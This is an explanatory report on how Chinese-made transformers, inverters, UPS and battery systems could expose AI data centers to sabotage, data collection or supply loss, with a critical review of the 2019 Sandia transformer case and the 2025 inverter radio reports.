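# Chinese-made transformers, inverters and other power equipment at AI data centers

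## How electricity reaches an AI campus and what unsafe equipment could do

An AI campus is a group of data centers on one site where a company trains AI models or runs them for users. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts conventional data centers at under 30 megawatts (MW) and large AI sites at hundreds of megawatts or even gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly what a mid-sized American city draws continuously, according to *Electrotech Moneyball* (Benich, Stewart and Krejsa), a Carnegie Mellon paper on energy supply chains.

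All of that power passes through transformers, switchgear, batteries and control equipment before it reaches a chip, and many campuses also burn gas on site to generate some of their own. Chinese companies build part of this equipment, and some of it stays connected to its manufacturer for years after the sale. Officials in Washington fear that Beijing could use that position to shut equipment down, gather information from it, or withhold it. In 2021 the US National Intelligence Council judged that China's lead in transformers, circuit breakers and inverters for ultra-high-voltage lines "creates cyber vulnerability risks". Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks* reproduces the passage, which concerns the opportunity this lead gives China and describes no incident.

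The concern is more justified for some equipment than for others. Someone could send instructions to a battery controller, but not to a steel core that may arrive in the same shipment.

### From the transmission line to the chip

Electric power is voltage times current, so a line can deliver the same power as a small current at high voltage or a large current at low voltage. Grids use three-phase alternating current (AC), and the current in each of the three phases is

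I = P / (√3 × V)

where P is the power and V the voltage between phases. (The formula assumes unity power factor, meaning that all of the current does useful work.) A 1 GW campus therefore draws about 1,670 amperes per phase at 345 kilovolts (kV), a common transmission voltage, and about 16,700 amperes at 34.5 kV. At 480 volts, the usual level inside an American data center, it would draw 1.2 million. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the drop from 345 kV to 34.5 kV alone multiplies the loss in a given wire by a hundred. Power for a campus has to arrive at high voltage and come down in stages, with the last stages close to the servers. Mohammadi and colleagues accordingly write that sites above 100 MW should connect to the transmission grid, although utilities share no standard voltage for doing so.

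The line ends at a substation, where transformers change the voltage and switchgear connects, isolates and protects the circuits. The largest and most expensive items there are the large power transformers, rated at roughly 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the unit of transformer capacity) or more. A 1 GW campus needs several. In each, alternating current in one copper winding sets up a changing magnetic field in a steel core, and the field induces a voltage in a second winding. The ratio of turns between the windings sets the ratio of voltages, so a ten-to-one ratio takes 345 kV down to 34.5 kV. The copper, steel and insulating oil that make up a conventional transformer cannot receive commands. Golden, in *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem*, calls such a transformer "fundamentally a passive device", with a basic design more than a century old.

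Some equipment attached to a transformer can be controlled remotely. One example is the tap changer, which corrects the voltage when it drifts as loads on the grid come and go. It moves the connection to one winding along a row of contact points, which slightly changes the turns ratio. An on-load tap changer does this while the transformer carries current. A small controller measures the voltage and triggers each move. A utility's purchase specification on BidNet Direct, a tender site, requires twenty such controllers with serial and Ethernet connections. It also requires panels that let SCADA, the utility's remote supervisory system, switch between automatic and manual operation. The panels include a cut-out switch so that the owner can block SCADA control.

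The other attachments are monitors. Control Global's *Large electric transformers are subject to cyber attacks which can cause outages*, a commentator's blog post, lists sensors for tap position, winding temperature, gases in the oil and the condition of the bushings (the insulated terminals where the lines enter the tank). Monitors mostly just report readings, but they matter for safety because operators and automatic systems act on those readings.

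A faulty tap-changer controller can ruin the transformer it controls. *The Chinese hardware backdoors can cause transformer failures* (2020), an earlier post on the same Control Global blog, describes how a firmware failure in a tap-changer control led to the failure of an auxiliary transformer at a nuclear plant. The post says such a transformer costs more than $5 million and takes months to repair or replace. The failure was an accident, which shows that faulty control code can cause physical damage even without an attacker. The post also alleges that Chinese-made transformers contain hardware backdoors that could cause the same failure.

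Protective relays monitor the circuits for faults such as short circuits. A relay measures current and voltage through small instrument transformers and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings cross a limit in its settings. The American company Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories introduced the first commercially available digital relay in 1984, according to a case study published by NIST, the US standards institute. A modern relay is a small computer with communication ports. Bad settings can make it disconnect a healthy circuit or leave a faulty one energized long enough to cause a fire.

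From the substation, medium-voltage cables run to smaller transformers beside the server halls, which lower the voltage to about 480 volts. These transformers are also mostly passive. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), an active device made up of a converter from AC to direct current (DC), a battery, and a converter back to AC. The UPS keeps the servers running through a disturbance until backup generators start. Distribution units then split the power among the racks, where more converters lower the voltage to 48 volts DC and finally to about 1 volt at the chip.

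Mohammadi and colleagues describe the traditional UPS as a passive protective device because it reacts only to problems with its own power supply. Newer "grid-interactive" models can also respond to external signals by moving part or all of the load from the grid to their batteries and, where the rules allow it, sending power back. This earns money for the owner and helps the grid. It also means that the equipment that protects the servers from outages now has a legitimate channel for outside commands.

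The settings of this equipment can affect the wider grid even without a malicious command. When a transmission fault in Virginia led several data centers to switch to backup power at once, the grid lost 1,500 MW of load, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. Generation suddenly exceeded demand, and operators had to intervene. For this reason, the 2026 guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* from NERC, which writes North American grid reliability standards, calls for owners to provide models of their UPS transfer logic and generator synchronization. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* reports that a later stage of this effort is partly compulsory, with a NERC alert directing planners to collect UPS configurations, protection settings and trip behavior.

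The division between passive transformers and active electronics is also starting to blur. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Grid to Chip* that a rack drawing 1 MW would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts, and no practical rack has room for that much copper. At 800 volts DC, the current falls to 1,250 amperes. NVIDIA, the chip maker, introduced an 800-volt design in 2025, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026). *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the last step in this shift as the solid-state transformer, which replaces the iron-and-copper unit with fast semiconductor converters and feeds medium-voltage grid power straight into the DC system. Golden reports that one startup, Amperesand, planned its first commercial deliveries for 2026. A solid-state transformer depends on software throughout because it regulates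 voltage and directs power in real time, so buyers will have to treat it as a computer, which they did not have to do with the smaller transformers it replaces.

### Power made on site

RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) distinguishes three ways a campus can get its electricity. Front-of-the-meter supply comes from generation on the utility's side of the connection. Behind-the-meter supply comes from generation on the customer's side, usually on the campus itself. Bridge power is off-grid supply that typically runs a site until its utility connection is ready. Benich and colleagues cite an estimate that behind-the-meter and co-located generation will meet 25 to 33% of the growth in data center demand through 2030, mostly from gas-fired plants paired with batteries.

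Gas turbines burn fuel to spin a generator. Gas engines do the same with pistons, and come in smaller units that a site can add one at a time. Both have a digital control system that regulates fuel, speed and voltage and shuts the machine down when a reading leaves its safe range. Backup generators, mostly diesel, have simpler controllers that start them within seconds of a power failure and synchronize them with the site's electrical system.

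A battery energy storage system (BESS) combines passive cells, which store energy chemically, with active electronics and software. A battery management system monitors the cells' temperature and charge and controls when they can charge or discharge. Inverters convert their direct current into alternating current, and control software runs the whole installation, often through a cloud service. Benich and colleagues report that some in the trade call the cells "electrolyte goo" and argue that policy should treat them separately from the control layer, though the two share one label and often one container. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, a campus battery can supply full load for one to four hours. When a campus is disconnected from the grid, the battery's inverters may also set the voltage and frequency that every other machine follows, so a fault in their software would affect the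 whole campus.

The supply route also determines who is responsible for the equipment. With front-of-the-meter supply, much of the exposure is in equipment that the campus neither chose nor controls. Behind the meter, the campus operator chooses the equipment and is responsible for it, mostly outside the federal security rules, which cover large power plants and high-voltage transmission. Krejsa estimates in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* that only 10 to 20% of the US electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight. A site on bridge power has no utility to fall back on, so if its own generation fails, it has only its UPS and batteries.

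### Sabotage, data collection and loss of supply

Public argument about Chinese equipment tends to treat three risks as one. Remote sabotage means someone elsewhere uses the equipment's electronics to switch it off, damage it or make it malfunction. Data collection means the equipment sends out information about the site. Loss of supply means the owner can't get a replacement, spare part or software fix, whether because of an embargo, war, bankruptcy or a backlog of orders.

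| Equipment | Can take commands | Remote sabotage | Data collection | Loss of supply or spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer core, windings, oil | No | No | No | Severe: built to order |
| Tap-changer controller and monitors | Controller yes; monitors mostly report | Yes | Load and condition of the transformer | Parts, firmware |
| Switchgear and breakers | Through relays or controllers | Through relays or controllers | Little | Long waits |
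| Digital protective relays | Yes | Yes | Load, faults, switching | Parts, firmware |
| UPS | Yes | Yes | Load of each hall | Batteries, converters, firmware |
| BESS cells | No | No | No | Replacement cells |
| BESS management, inverters, software | Yes | Yes | Charging pattern, site load | Parts, firmware, cloud service |
| Turbines, engines, backup generators | Yes, in their controllers | Yes | Output and fuel use | Engine and turbine parts |
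| Solid-state transformers | Yes | Yes | Load | Power semiconductors, magnets |

A "yes" under sabotage or data collection means only that the hardware makes it possible. Someone still needs access to the device, and its owner can block many ways of getting it.

Remote access to power equipment often exists for ordinary reasons. Makers build remote control into firmware to diagnose faults and send updates, as Benich and colleagues point out, but someone could in principle use the same channel to degrade or disable a machine. *Securing the Modern Grid*, a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report by Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, adds that utilities, developers, integrators, makers and service firms all have some access to modern grid equipment, so one careless party exposes the rest. Attackers can also exploit a maker's update channel without the maker's cooperation. In 2020 Russian state-backed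 hackers put malicious code into a routine update of SolarWinds, an American IT management product, and the company's own update channel delivered it to thousands of organizations. Benich and colleagues describe Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that US officials attribute to China, as a patient movement from internet-connected networks into control systems, a route that doesn't depend on who made the equipment.

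Data collection gets the least attention of the three, but a rival might learn more from it at an AI campus than at a factory. Thousands of processors work in lockstep during training, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe how their power draw jumps and falls as the job computes, idles and saves its progress. This suggests that a maker with continuous readings from a UPS or battery could estimate how much computing a site does and when a long training run starts, stalls or ends. Satellite images and utility filings already show the size of a campus, but the timing of its work would be harder to learn from other sources.

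An equipment shortage can leave a data center without power even when no one intends harm. Bazilian and Baker (2026), in *Short circuit*, describe two newly built data centers in Silicon Valley that stood idle because the equipment to supply them with electricity was not available. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, report transformer lead times of up to two years, four times the level before 2022. They project that by 2030, if demand grows fast, the United States will be short of about 28.5% of the transformers, inverters, UPS and similar equipment it needs. That figure is less precise than it looks, because they had no consistent data on factory capacity and used the supply of copper, steel and other materials as a stand-in. A shortage of winding machines or skilled workers would add to the shortfall.

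China could also cut off supplies deliberately. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, and by May 2025 the Rotterdam price had risen more than 150% above its level before the restrictions, according to Golden. One family of the power semiconductors used in new data center equipment contains gallium. Installed equipment keeps running when exports stop, however. Benich and colleagues' central distinction is that a supply cutoff works over weeks and months by slowing construction and repair, while an adversary can use a compromised control layer to disable equipment at a moment of its choosing.

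Harmful commands and slow replacement are separate risks, but a large transformer is exposed to both. If a command trips a breaker, staff can close it again within hours once they understand what happened, but if it wrecks a transformer, the length of the outage depends almost entirely on how soon another can arrive. Keeping a compatible spare on site helps protect a campus against both risks.

### Availability and model weights

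Unsafe power equipment, then, mainly threatens the availability of computing. The harm to a training run depends on how long the outage lasts. Developers save checkpoints of a model as it trains and can resume from the latest one, so a short blackout loses only the work done since that checkpoint and the time needed to restart. Song and colleagues value such interruptible jobs at less than a tenth as much per unit of electricity as services that customers expect on demand. A short failure therefore hurts a site that serves users more than one that trains models. A failure lasting many months would do much more harm to training, because it would idle the chips for a good part of the time they remain competitive.

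Theft of a model's weights is a separate worry. The weights are the learned numbers that make the model work, and anyone who copies them has the model. They are stored on servers and storage systems linked by a computing network, which Mohammadi and colleagues describe separately from the power system. A transformer monitor or an inverter could help a thief only if it had a data connection to the machines that handle the weights, either directly or through shared management software and accounts. The intruder would then have to get past the access controls on those machines, find the weights in readable form, and have a way to get the copy out.

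An undocumented radio in a power cabinet could carry data past the site's firewall, but only if the data had already reached the cabinet. It would also be slow. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sending it at a steady 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days. Electrical readings from a substation could not be used to rebuild a model, because they only show the combined power draw of tens of thousands of chips. The most likely weak point is power-monitoring software that runs on the same network as the servers and uses the same administrator passwords. An operator can check for that without knowing where the equipment was made.

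### Four meanings of "Chinese"

Reports call equipment Chinese on four grounds, including where it was assembled and who owns the maker. "Chinese-made" properly means that final assembly took place in China. Equipment from a Chinese company's factory in Mexico is therefore not Chinese-made, but the parent company is subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organizations and citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. Benich and colleagues interpret the law to mean that manufacturers cannot refuse a demand to alter firmware.

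The third ground is the origin of parts, and its implications depend on the part. China produces 56% of the world's grain-oriented electrical steel, which is used in transformer cores, by Golden's figures. For a transformer built elsewhere, using that steel creates only the risk of a supply cutoff. A cellular module is different because it communicates. Benich and colleagues report that Chinese vendors held as much as 90% of the market for such modules in 2025, and an American-branded inverter assembled in the United States may well contain a Chinese module.

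The last ground is remote access, meaning who can read the equipment or change its settings from elsewhere. MRO, a regional grid reliability organization, reports in *Supply Chain Compromise* that manufacturers now monitor, control and maintain equipment for many customers through remote connections. That access may be held by the manufacturer, a local distributor, a software firm or the site's owner alone.

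Loss of supply, sabotage and data collection are separate concerns that depend on different facts. Culler and colleagues write that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90% of essential grid components, including inverters, batteries and control systems. That figure doesn't show how much of the equipment American sites buy or who can log in to it. The risk to supply depends on where equipment is assembled and where its parts come from. The risk of sabotage or data collection depends first on whether anyone has remote access, and then on who could compel or deceive the people who have it. A saboteur abroad could not send commands to a Chinese-made transformer with no tap-changer controller and no network connection, but a battery assembled in Texas may take commands from a server in Shenzhen.

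## The Chinese transformer sent to Sandia in 2019

In the summer of 2019, the US Department of Energy (DOE) sent a new Chinese-made transformer to one of its national laboratories instead of to the Colorado substation that needed it. The department has never published the laboratory's findings. AI campuses buy transformers of the same class, and people who want Chinese equipment out of the grid often cite the case as proof that such a transformer can hide a remote off switch. The public evidence for this claim consists of statements by two people, neither of whom has given enough technical detail for anyone to check it.

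DOE officials were worried about these imports before the ship arrived. *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) reported that in April 2019 Charles Durant, the department's deputy director of counterintelligence, said over 200 Chinese transformers had entered the US energy sector in ten years and "before that, there were zero". Trade data in *Complaint and Petition* (Mabee, 2021), a private citizen's complaint to federal regulators, support his first figure but not the zero. The United States imported 211 Chinese-made units rated above 100 MVA from 2009 through 2018, and nine units above 10 MVA from 2006 through 2008, at least four of them above 100 MVA. Neither count shows who owned the factories, and Sobczak and Behr note that the European firms Siemens and ABB have also invested in transformer plants in China.

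### From the order to the laboratory

The buyer was the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a DOE agency that sells power from federal dams to utilities across the West. On September 26, 2017, it ordered a transformer for its Ault substation in Colorado from Jiangsu Huapeng Transformer Company, a manufacturer in Changzhou. Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*, the fullest account, puts the weight at 500,000 pounds and the price at nearly $3 million. Control Global gives the winning bid as $2,478,000 and cites an engineer's estimate that a comparable unit would normally cost $3.2 to $3.75 million.

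The same engineer noticed that WAPA's specification did not require anyone to visit the factory during construction. Utilities typically send witnesses to watch a transformer this expensive being built, according to Sobczak and Behr. If WAPA sent nobody, it would have had to rely on the maker's account of what was in the tank and cabinets. That would be a reason to inspect the unit on arrival, even without a tip that something was wrong.

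Jiangsu Huapeng shipped the transformer from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. Jim Cai, its North American representative, told Vice that the company had planned to take it to Ault on a special railroad car and install it there. Before the ship docked, WAPA told the company to cancel the transport and installation and said it would not buy a warranty. Buyers of such specialized equipment almost always buy the warranty, so WAPA had probably decided by then not to put the transformer into service. WAPA itself moved the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, New Mexico.

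About a month later, on September 25, WAPA gave a $6.1 million contract to Taurean General Services, a Texas firm, without inviting other bids. The contract covered a transformer for Ault, another transformer for a second site and a shunt reactor, which is a coil that holds down the voltage on a lightly loaded line. Public records list the place of performance as Croatia. The purchase is little evidence that Sandia had found something, because WAPA had given up the warranty before anyone at Sandia could have opened a cabinet and presumably needed a replacement either way.

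The public heard nothing until May 2020, the month President Trump signed an order restricting foreign grid equipment. On May 20 the trade magazine CSO published an interview in which a Jiangsu Huapeng manager described a US sale in which the transformer never reached the site (Conway, Lee and Shearer, 2020, *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7*). A week later Rebecca Smith of the Wall Street Journal reported that federal officials had taken the transformer at the port and sent it to Sandia. Some of Smith's sources said officials probably suspected that someone had given its electronics a hidden ability to monitor or disable the unit. Those sources did not know whether Sandia had found any such alteration. *The plot thickens* (Alrich, 2020) quotes this caveat, but most later retellings omit it.

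The Journal called the diversion a seizure. Other sources told Behr and Vasquez, in *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* (2020), that it was not a seizure, because WAPA is part of DOE and DOE headquarters only wanted the equipment tested. Cai also rejected the word, saying that WAPA had paid in full and that what it did with the unit was "not our business". A company spokesman made the same argument in *Chinese transformer provider clarifies foreign media report* (2020), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

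They are right about the ownership. DOE redirected its own property, which requires no warrant or finding of wrongdoing. But that does not make the test routine. Behr and Vasquez also heard from people familiar with the case that Bruce Walker, the assistant secretary who ran DOE's Office of Electricity, and his team had suspicions about Jiangsu Huapeng's transformers.

### Where a hidden function could sit

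Cai said Jiangsu Huapeng had built the unit to WAPA's instructions, with electronic accessories from US and British manufacturers. WAPA chose those suppliers, according to Transformer Technology's *U.S. seized a power transformer shipped from China*, a summary of the Journal's report. Duane Highley, who ran the power cooperative Tri-State and co-chaired the industry's security council, told Behr and Vasquez that US companies had made most of the digital controls and that these had traveled with the transformer.

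If so, the transformer contained few electronics designed by its Chinese maker, which would have been the most obvious place to hide something. Tampering was still possible, because a device's brand shows who designed it but not who handled it last. If the factory fitted the accessories before shipment, someone there could have altered them, swapped in counterfeits or added a part that appeared on no drawing.

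The Journal identified the suspect part as a monitor that detects deterioration in the transformer's insulating oil. Andrew Ginter of Waterfall Security, an industrial security firm, told Behr and Vasquez that an attacker could make such a monitor send false reports that interrupt the flow of power, or use it to reach other computers on the substation's network. He said nobody had publicly reported such an attack or found malicious software in a transformer component.

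Tom Alrich, a consultant on grid security rules, and Kevin Perry, who has audited utilities' compliance with them, thought a false reading would do little harm. *Joe Weiss solves the mystery!* (Alrich, 2020) and a companion post argue that a false alarm would bring out a crew, who would find a healthy transformer and stop trusting the monitor. A false all-clear would do harm only if the transformer were already failing. An attacker would have to cause that failure by physically damaging the transformer, as gunmen did at California's Metcalf substation in 2013, when they cut the communications cables and then shot holes in the transformers to drain the oil.

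This argument assumes that a person reads the alarm before anything happens. Owners can also wire some sensors to trip a breaker automatically, in which case a false signal takes the transformer out of service. The outage might last hours, but it would still be serious for a campus that depends on one or two large transformers if someone could cause it repeatedly.

Destroying the transformer remotely would be harder. Craig Stiegemeier, an ABB product manager, had no real concern about where the core and coils were made, but told Sobczak and Behr that a hacker might in theory overheat a digitized transformer by manipulating its tap changer or the gauges that start its cooling fans. Alrich had first written that transformers as large as this one have no tap changers. After Orlando Stevenson of NERC pointed out that tap changers have their own microprocessor controllers, Alrich and Perry accepted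 that malware in those controllers could harm the grid if it struck several substations at once. Perry noted that the controller is always outside the transformer and is not always made by the transformer's manufacturer.

An attacker would also need a way to send the command. A command sent over the substation's network would have to get past the owner's firewall. A hidden radio avoids the firewall, but a closed steel tank blocks radio signals, so the antenna would have to be on the outside or in one of the cabinets, where an inspector can look for it. A timer needs no connection, but Conway and colleagues point out that it could go off when the attack would achieve nothing.

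### The claim of a hardware backdoor

Joe Weiss, an engineer and consultant on control-system security, made the allegation on May 11, 2020, two weeks before the Journal's story. He wrote in Control Global's *Emergency Executive Order 13920* that a Chinese transformer had reached a US utility and that site acceptance testing, the checks a buyer makes on delivery, had found electronics "that should NOT have been part of the transformer". He called these parts hardware backdoors, said the transformer was now at a government installation, and presented the May order as the response. The post names no source, utility or manufacturer and does not describe the electronics.

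The account doesn't fit the Ault transformer, which couldn't have failed a test at a utility's site because it never reached one. Either Weiss had some of the details wrong or the post was about a different transformer. Conway and colleagues could not tell from the published articles whether one transformer or two were involved.

Weiss's later account involves two transformers. In the 2024 SecurityInfoWatch article *The U.S. electric industry is not responding to cyber-vulnerable Chinese equipment*, Weiss writes that the May order responded to backdoors in a transformer "installed in a critical substation", and that worry about what else might be out there led DOE to send a transformer to Sandia. The earlier discovery in this version would explain why WAPA changed its plans before the ship docked, but the general suspicion that Durant and others had voiced in April would explain it equally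 well. That same month, Sobczak and Behr wrote that nobody had yet found a deliberately faulty or booby-trapped component in Chinese equipment.

Specialists also objected to the kind of attack that Weiss described. The 2020 post says the backdoors could cause "an Aurora or other type of damaging event". Aurora was a 2007 test in which Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator by remote command. In this kind of attack, a breaker briefly disconnects the machine from the grid, then closes again after the rotor has drifted out of step. The grid forces the rotor back into step hard enough to break it. A transformer has no rotor, and Alrich quotes Perry as saying that no such vulnerability exists for transformers. Conway and colleagues found that the published work on Aurora treated transformer damage only as an unlikely side effect of an attack on a nearby rotating machine.

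An attacker could in principle use the transformer's electronics to reach the protective relays that control nearby breakers, and Weiss's post mentions relays. The phrase "other type of damaging event" is too vague to test.

Conway and colleagues, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, gave the claim a credibility score of 0 out of 5, which on their scale means "cannot be determined", while 1 means "improbable". They withheld judgment because Weiss cited no source and did not appear to work for the utility concerned. Vice overstated their finding when it described the paper as dismantling the claim. They also suggested a more ordinary explanation for unexpected electronics, which is that a factory may unknowingly install cheap counterfeit parts sold by criminals.

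The SANS paper also argued that a state was unlikely to choose this method. Hackers with remote access can fix their mistakes, but hardware cannot be changed once it ships, and discovery would ruin the country's export trade. A backdoor that has to contact its operators for instructions would also be about as easy to detect as an ordinary intrusion. Weiss replied in SecurityInfoWatch that the paper relied on a network assessment and that network monitoring cannot detect this kind of hardware. His point about detection is fair, since a radio can bypass the monitored network, but it does not address the complaint about missing sources.

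Jiangsu Huapeng denies the allegations, and Cai told Behr and Vasquez that none of its 7,000 or more large units had ever had a cybersecurity incident, "not even this WAPA unit". But Cai also told the Journal that the company did not know what had happened to the transformer after it arrived, so the denial cannot cover what Sandia found. In Global Times, the industry analyst Xiang Ligang called for evidence instead of groundless allegations. Cai told Claims Journal (2020) that at least one American utility had canceled an award to the company after the May order.

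A security inspection remains the simplest explanation for the diversion, though Vice collected others. Cai thought DOE might blame a Jiangsu Huapeng transformer in New Jersey for the electrical fault that turned New York's sky blue in December 2018, but the utility, ConEd, traced that fault to voltage-monitoring equipment in its own substation. Cai also wondered whether Sandia wanted the unit for research on hybrid transformers, but engineers thought this unlikely because large transformers are custom-built. Others suggested that DOE meant to copy the design. Security specialists replied that the US government does not spy for private companies.

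### Saddler's statement and Mabee's complaint

The strongest evidence for a backdoor is a July 16, 2021 interview in which Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, said the laboratory had found added hardware that "had the ability for somebody in China to switch it off". Mabee quotes the remark in the complaint. Saddler's former job makes it plausible that he had access to the result, which distinguishes his statement from Weiss's. But in the quoted sentence he does not identify the hardware or explain how he knew about it. Weiss says the Sandia results were "highly classified". If they were, Saddler was either disclosing a secret or repeating a less precise account.

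Later writers presented this one remark as several confirmations. Mabee (2021), in *Chinese Transformer Threat Now Confirmed by Two Administrations*, paired it with the National Intelligence Council's judgment that China's lead in grid components creates cyber risks. That judgment does not describe any discovery. Industrial Cyber's *Chinese transformers in critical electric sector confirmed by two US administrations* repeated the pairing. By 2025, *Hidden Threats in Our Power Grid*, a blog post by the security vendor KnowBe4, was attributing the discovery to "recent investigations" while quoting the same interview.

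Mabee filed the complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission on August 26, 2021, asking it to order new reliability standards. Mabee argued that no rule required anyone to test Chinese equipment for vulnerabilities, whether already installed or newly imported. That argument does not depend on what Sandia found. Control Global reports that NERC asked the commission to dismiss the complaint on what Weiss calls a technicality.

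The complaint also covers the seller, Doubletree Systems, a California company headed by Cai that submitted the winning bid for Jiangsu Huapeng. Mabee found documents on Doubletree's website that call it an "XJ Group Company", and XJ Group belongs to State Grid, China's state-owned utility. The documents suggest that the sales agent has a link to the Chinese state, but the complaint cites no shareholder records and does not show that the state owns the manufacturer. Owning a sales agent doesn't give anyone access to the transformers it sells, but Doubletree also markets substation monitoring and automation systems, and who controls the company matters more for those products.

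### What official silence supports

WAPA's chief executive, Mark Gabriel, told Vice that the transformer's fate was "critical electric infrastructure information", a category DOE can withhold from the public. Some people took such refusals as an admission. "No comment to me is very much a comment," one of them said in Faithwire's *The Weak Link* (2021).

Silence is evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that DOE would be more likely to stay silent after finding one than after finding nothing. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, and expects silence 95% of the time after a bad result and 80% of the time after a clean one. Bayes' rule gives

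(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12

The silence raises the estimate from 10% to about 12%. These inputs are only illustrative, but the change would be similarly small for any two similar rates of silence. There are good reasons to expect similar rates, since publishing a clean result could show a foreign maker what Sandia checks for and would invite questions about why DOE had bought a second transformer.

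DOE sometimes publishes reassuring results. In 2026 it reported no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar inverters, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Its silence about the transformer is therefore a little more suspicious, though one example is weak evidence of what the department usually does.

Officials' actions are more informative than their silence. Jiangsu Huapeng had delivered more than 100 transformers in the United States and Canada, and a backdoor in one would raise immediate fears about the rest. Alrich argues that if a backdoor had been found, DOE would have held classified briefings for utilities. Neither Alrich nor Perry had heard of any, and in its briefings after the May order DOE told utilities that they did not have to do anything new for now. But DOE shared little with utilities in general,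 which weakens the argument. Highley told Behr and Vasquez that when the industry asked what the government could say about threats, the answer was "Google it".

Purchases also continued. Mabee counts 54 Chinese-made transformers above 100 MVA imported in 2020, more than in any earlier year, and sees the figure as evidence of negligence. But one would also expect purchases to continue if officials had no specific defect to warn buyers about.

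No result has emerged since. *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026) still cites the "seizure and examination" as a precedent without giving an outcome. *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* (Greig, 2026) reports that the White House, in its August 2026 order on grid equipment, warned only that such equipment may have backdoors. However, a public order could hardly have cited a classified finding.

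The continued imports and the apparent lack of warnings make it unlikely that the whole Jiangsu Huapeng fleet was built with a remote off switch. An unexplained or counterfeit part in a single transformer would fit the record better. Some officials could have judged that such a part could switch the unit off, while others saw no reason for a recall. This is conjecture. If Saddler was mistaken, an inspection that found nothing and that DOE never bothered to declassify would fit almost as well.

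## The communication devices reported in Chinese inverters in 2025

On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese inverters. An AI campus has inverters in its battery plant and its UPS units. As with the Sandia transformer, the allegation came from people who gave few details. But this time DOE circulated an analysis of about 30 inverters, and the press obtained the result.

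### Two unnamed sources

Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* relies on two people who had no permission to talk to the press. Both said that US experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to check its security had found the devices in some solar inverters. Only one of them said that experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers during the previous nine months.

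Neither source would name a manufacturer or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had opened. The counts matter because five radios in ten inverters of the same model would suggest a design decision at one factory, while five in several thousand might be a mix-up over parts. A model number would also have let owners check their own inverters for the devices.

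Utilities usually install firewalls to stop their inverters from communicating directly with China. The sources said an unlisted radio could let someone bypass the firewall and switch inverters off or change their settings. One source called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid".

That conclusion requires several things that Reuters did not report. A cellular radio needs power, an antenna whose signal can get out of the metal cabinet, and an account with a mobile network. To do harm, it must also be connected to the processor that runs the inverter. A radio attached only to a temperature logger can send readings out but can't switch anything off. An attacker would also have to control many inverters at once, because grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power plant.

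"Many" inverters could still be a small share of the Chinese inverters in use. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption in Europe. A trade association estimates that more than 200 GW of European solar capacity depends on inverters made in China, so an attacker would need to control at most 2% of that capacity.

In its reply to Reuters, DOE did not confirm the report or appear to deny it. A spokesperson said it was hard to get manufacturers to disclose and document what their products can do. "This functionality may not have malicious intent", the spokesperson added, but buyers needed to understand it fully.

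The department hoped to close the gap partly through software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. A radio is hardware, so it would appear on such a list only through the driver that runs it, and an accurate list could omit a radio that the firmware never uses. Utility Dive, a trade publication, nonetheless took these lists to be where makers disclose communication devices.

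Some readers noticed that the Reuters report contained little they could check. In *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025), pv magazine wrote that it could not verify the claims. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. China's embassy in Washington complained of a smear against the country's infrastructure achievements but did not address whether the devices existed.

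Others treated the matter as settled. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025) quotes the head of the main US solar trade body, who saw the report as another reason for Congress to keep tax credits for domestic manufacturing. A group of European solar manufacturers, which had asked earlier that month for limits on remote access by "high risk" Chinese makers, called the danger systemic. Both groups stood to gain from the policies they wanted, and neither offered evidence of its own. In a June 4 letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025), the signers cited the Reuters story and urged the Commerce Department to investigate Chinese components across the US grid.

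### Danish circuit boards and an American highway advisory

On May 21, a week after the earlier Reuters story, Jacobsen and McFarlane of Reuters reported that a routine examination of imported circuit boards in Denmark had found unexplained components. The boards were meant for equipment in the Danish energy supply. The discovery seemed to support the earlier story, but Jørgen Christensen, technical director of the trade association Green Power Denmark, would not say which country the boards came from or what the components could do. The public therefore did not know whether the components were radios or whether they were Chinese.

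In early June the association ruled out a link to solar inverters, pv magazine reported. By then the lobby group SolarPower Europe had responded to the discovery by urging the European Union to adopt strict cybersecurity rules for solar power. Christensen said throughout that he did not know whether anyone had meant harm, and that the parts should not have been there in any case. He also suggested a harmless explanation, that the manufacturer might have designed the boards for several uses. DK Havenergi reported that cooperation with the supplier was on hold.

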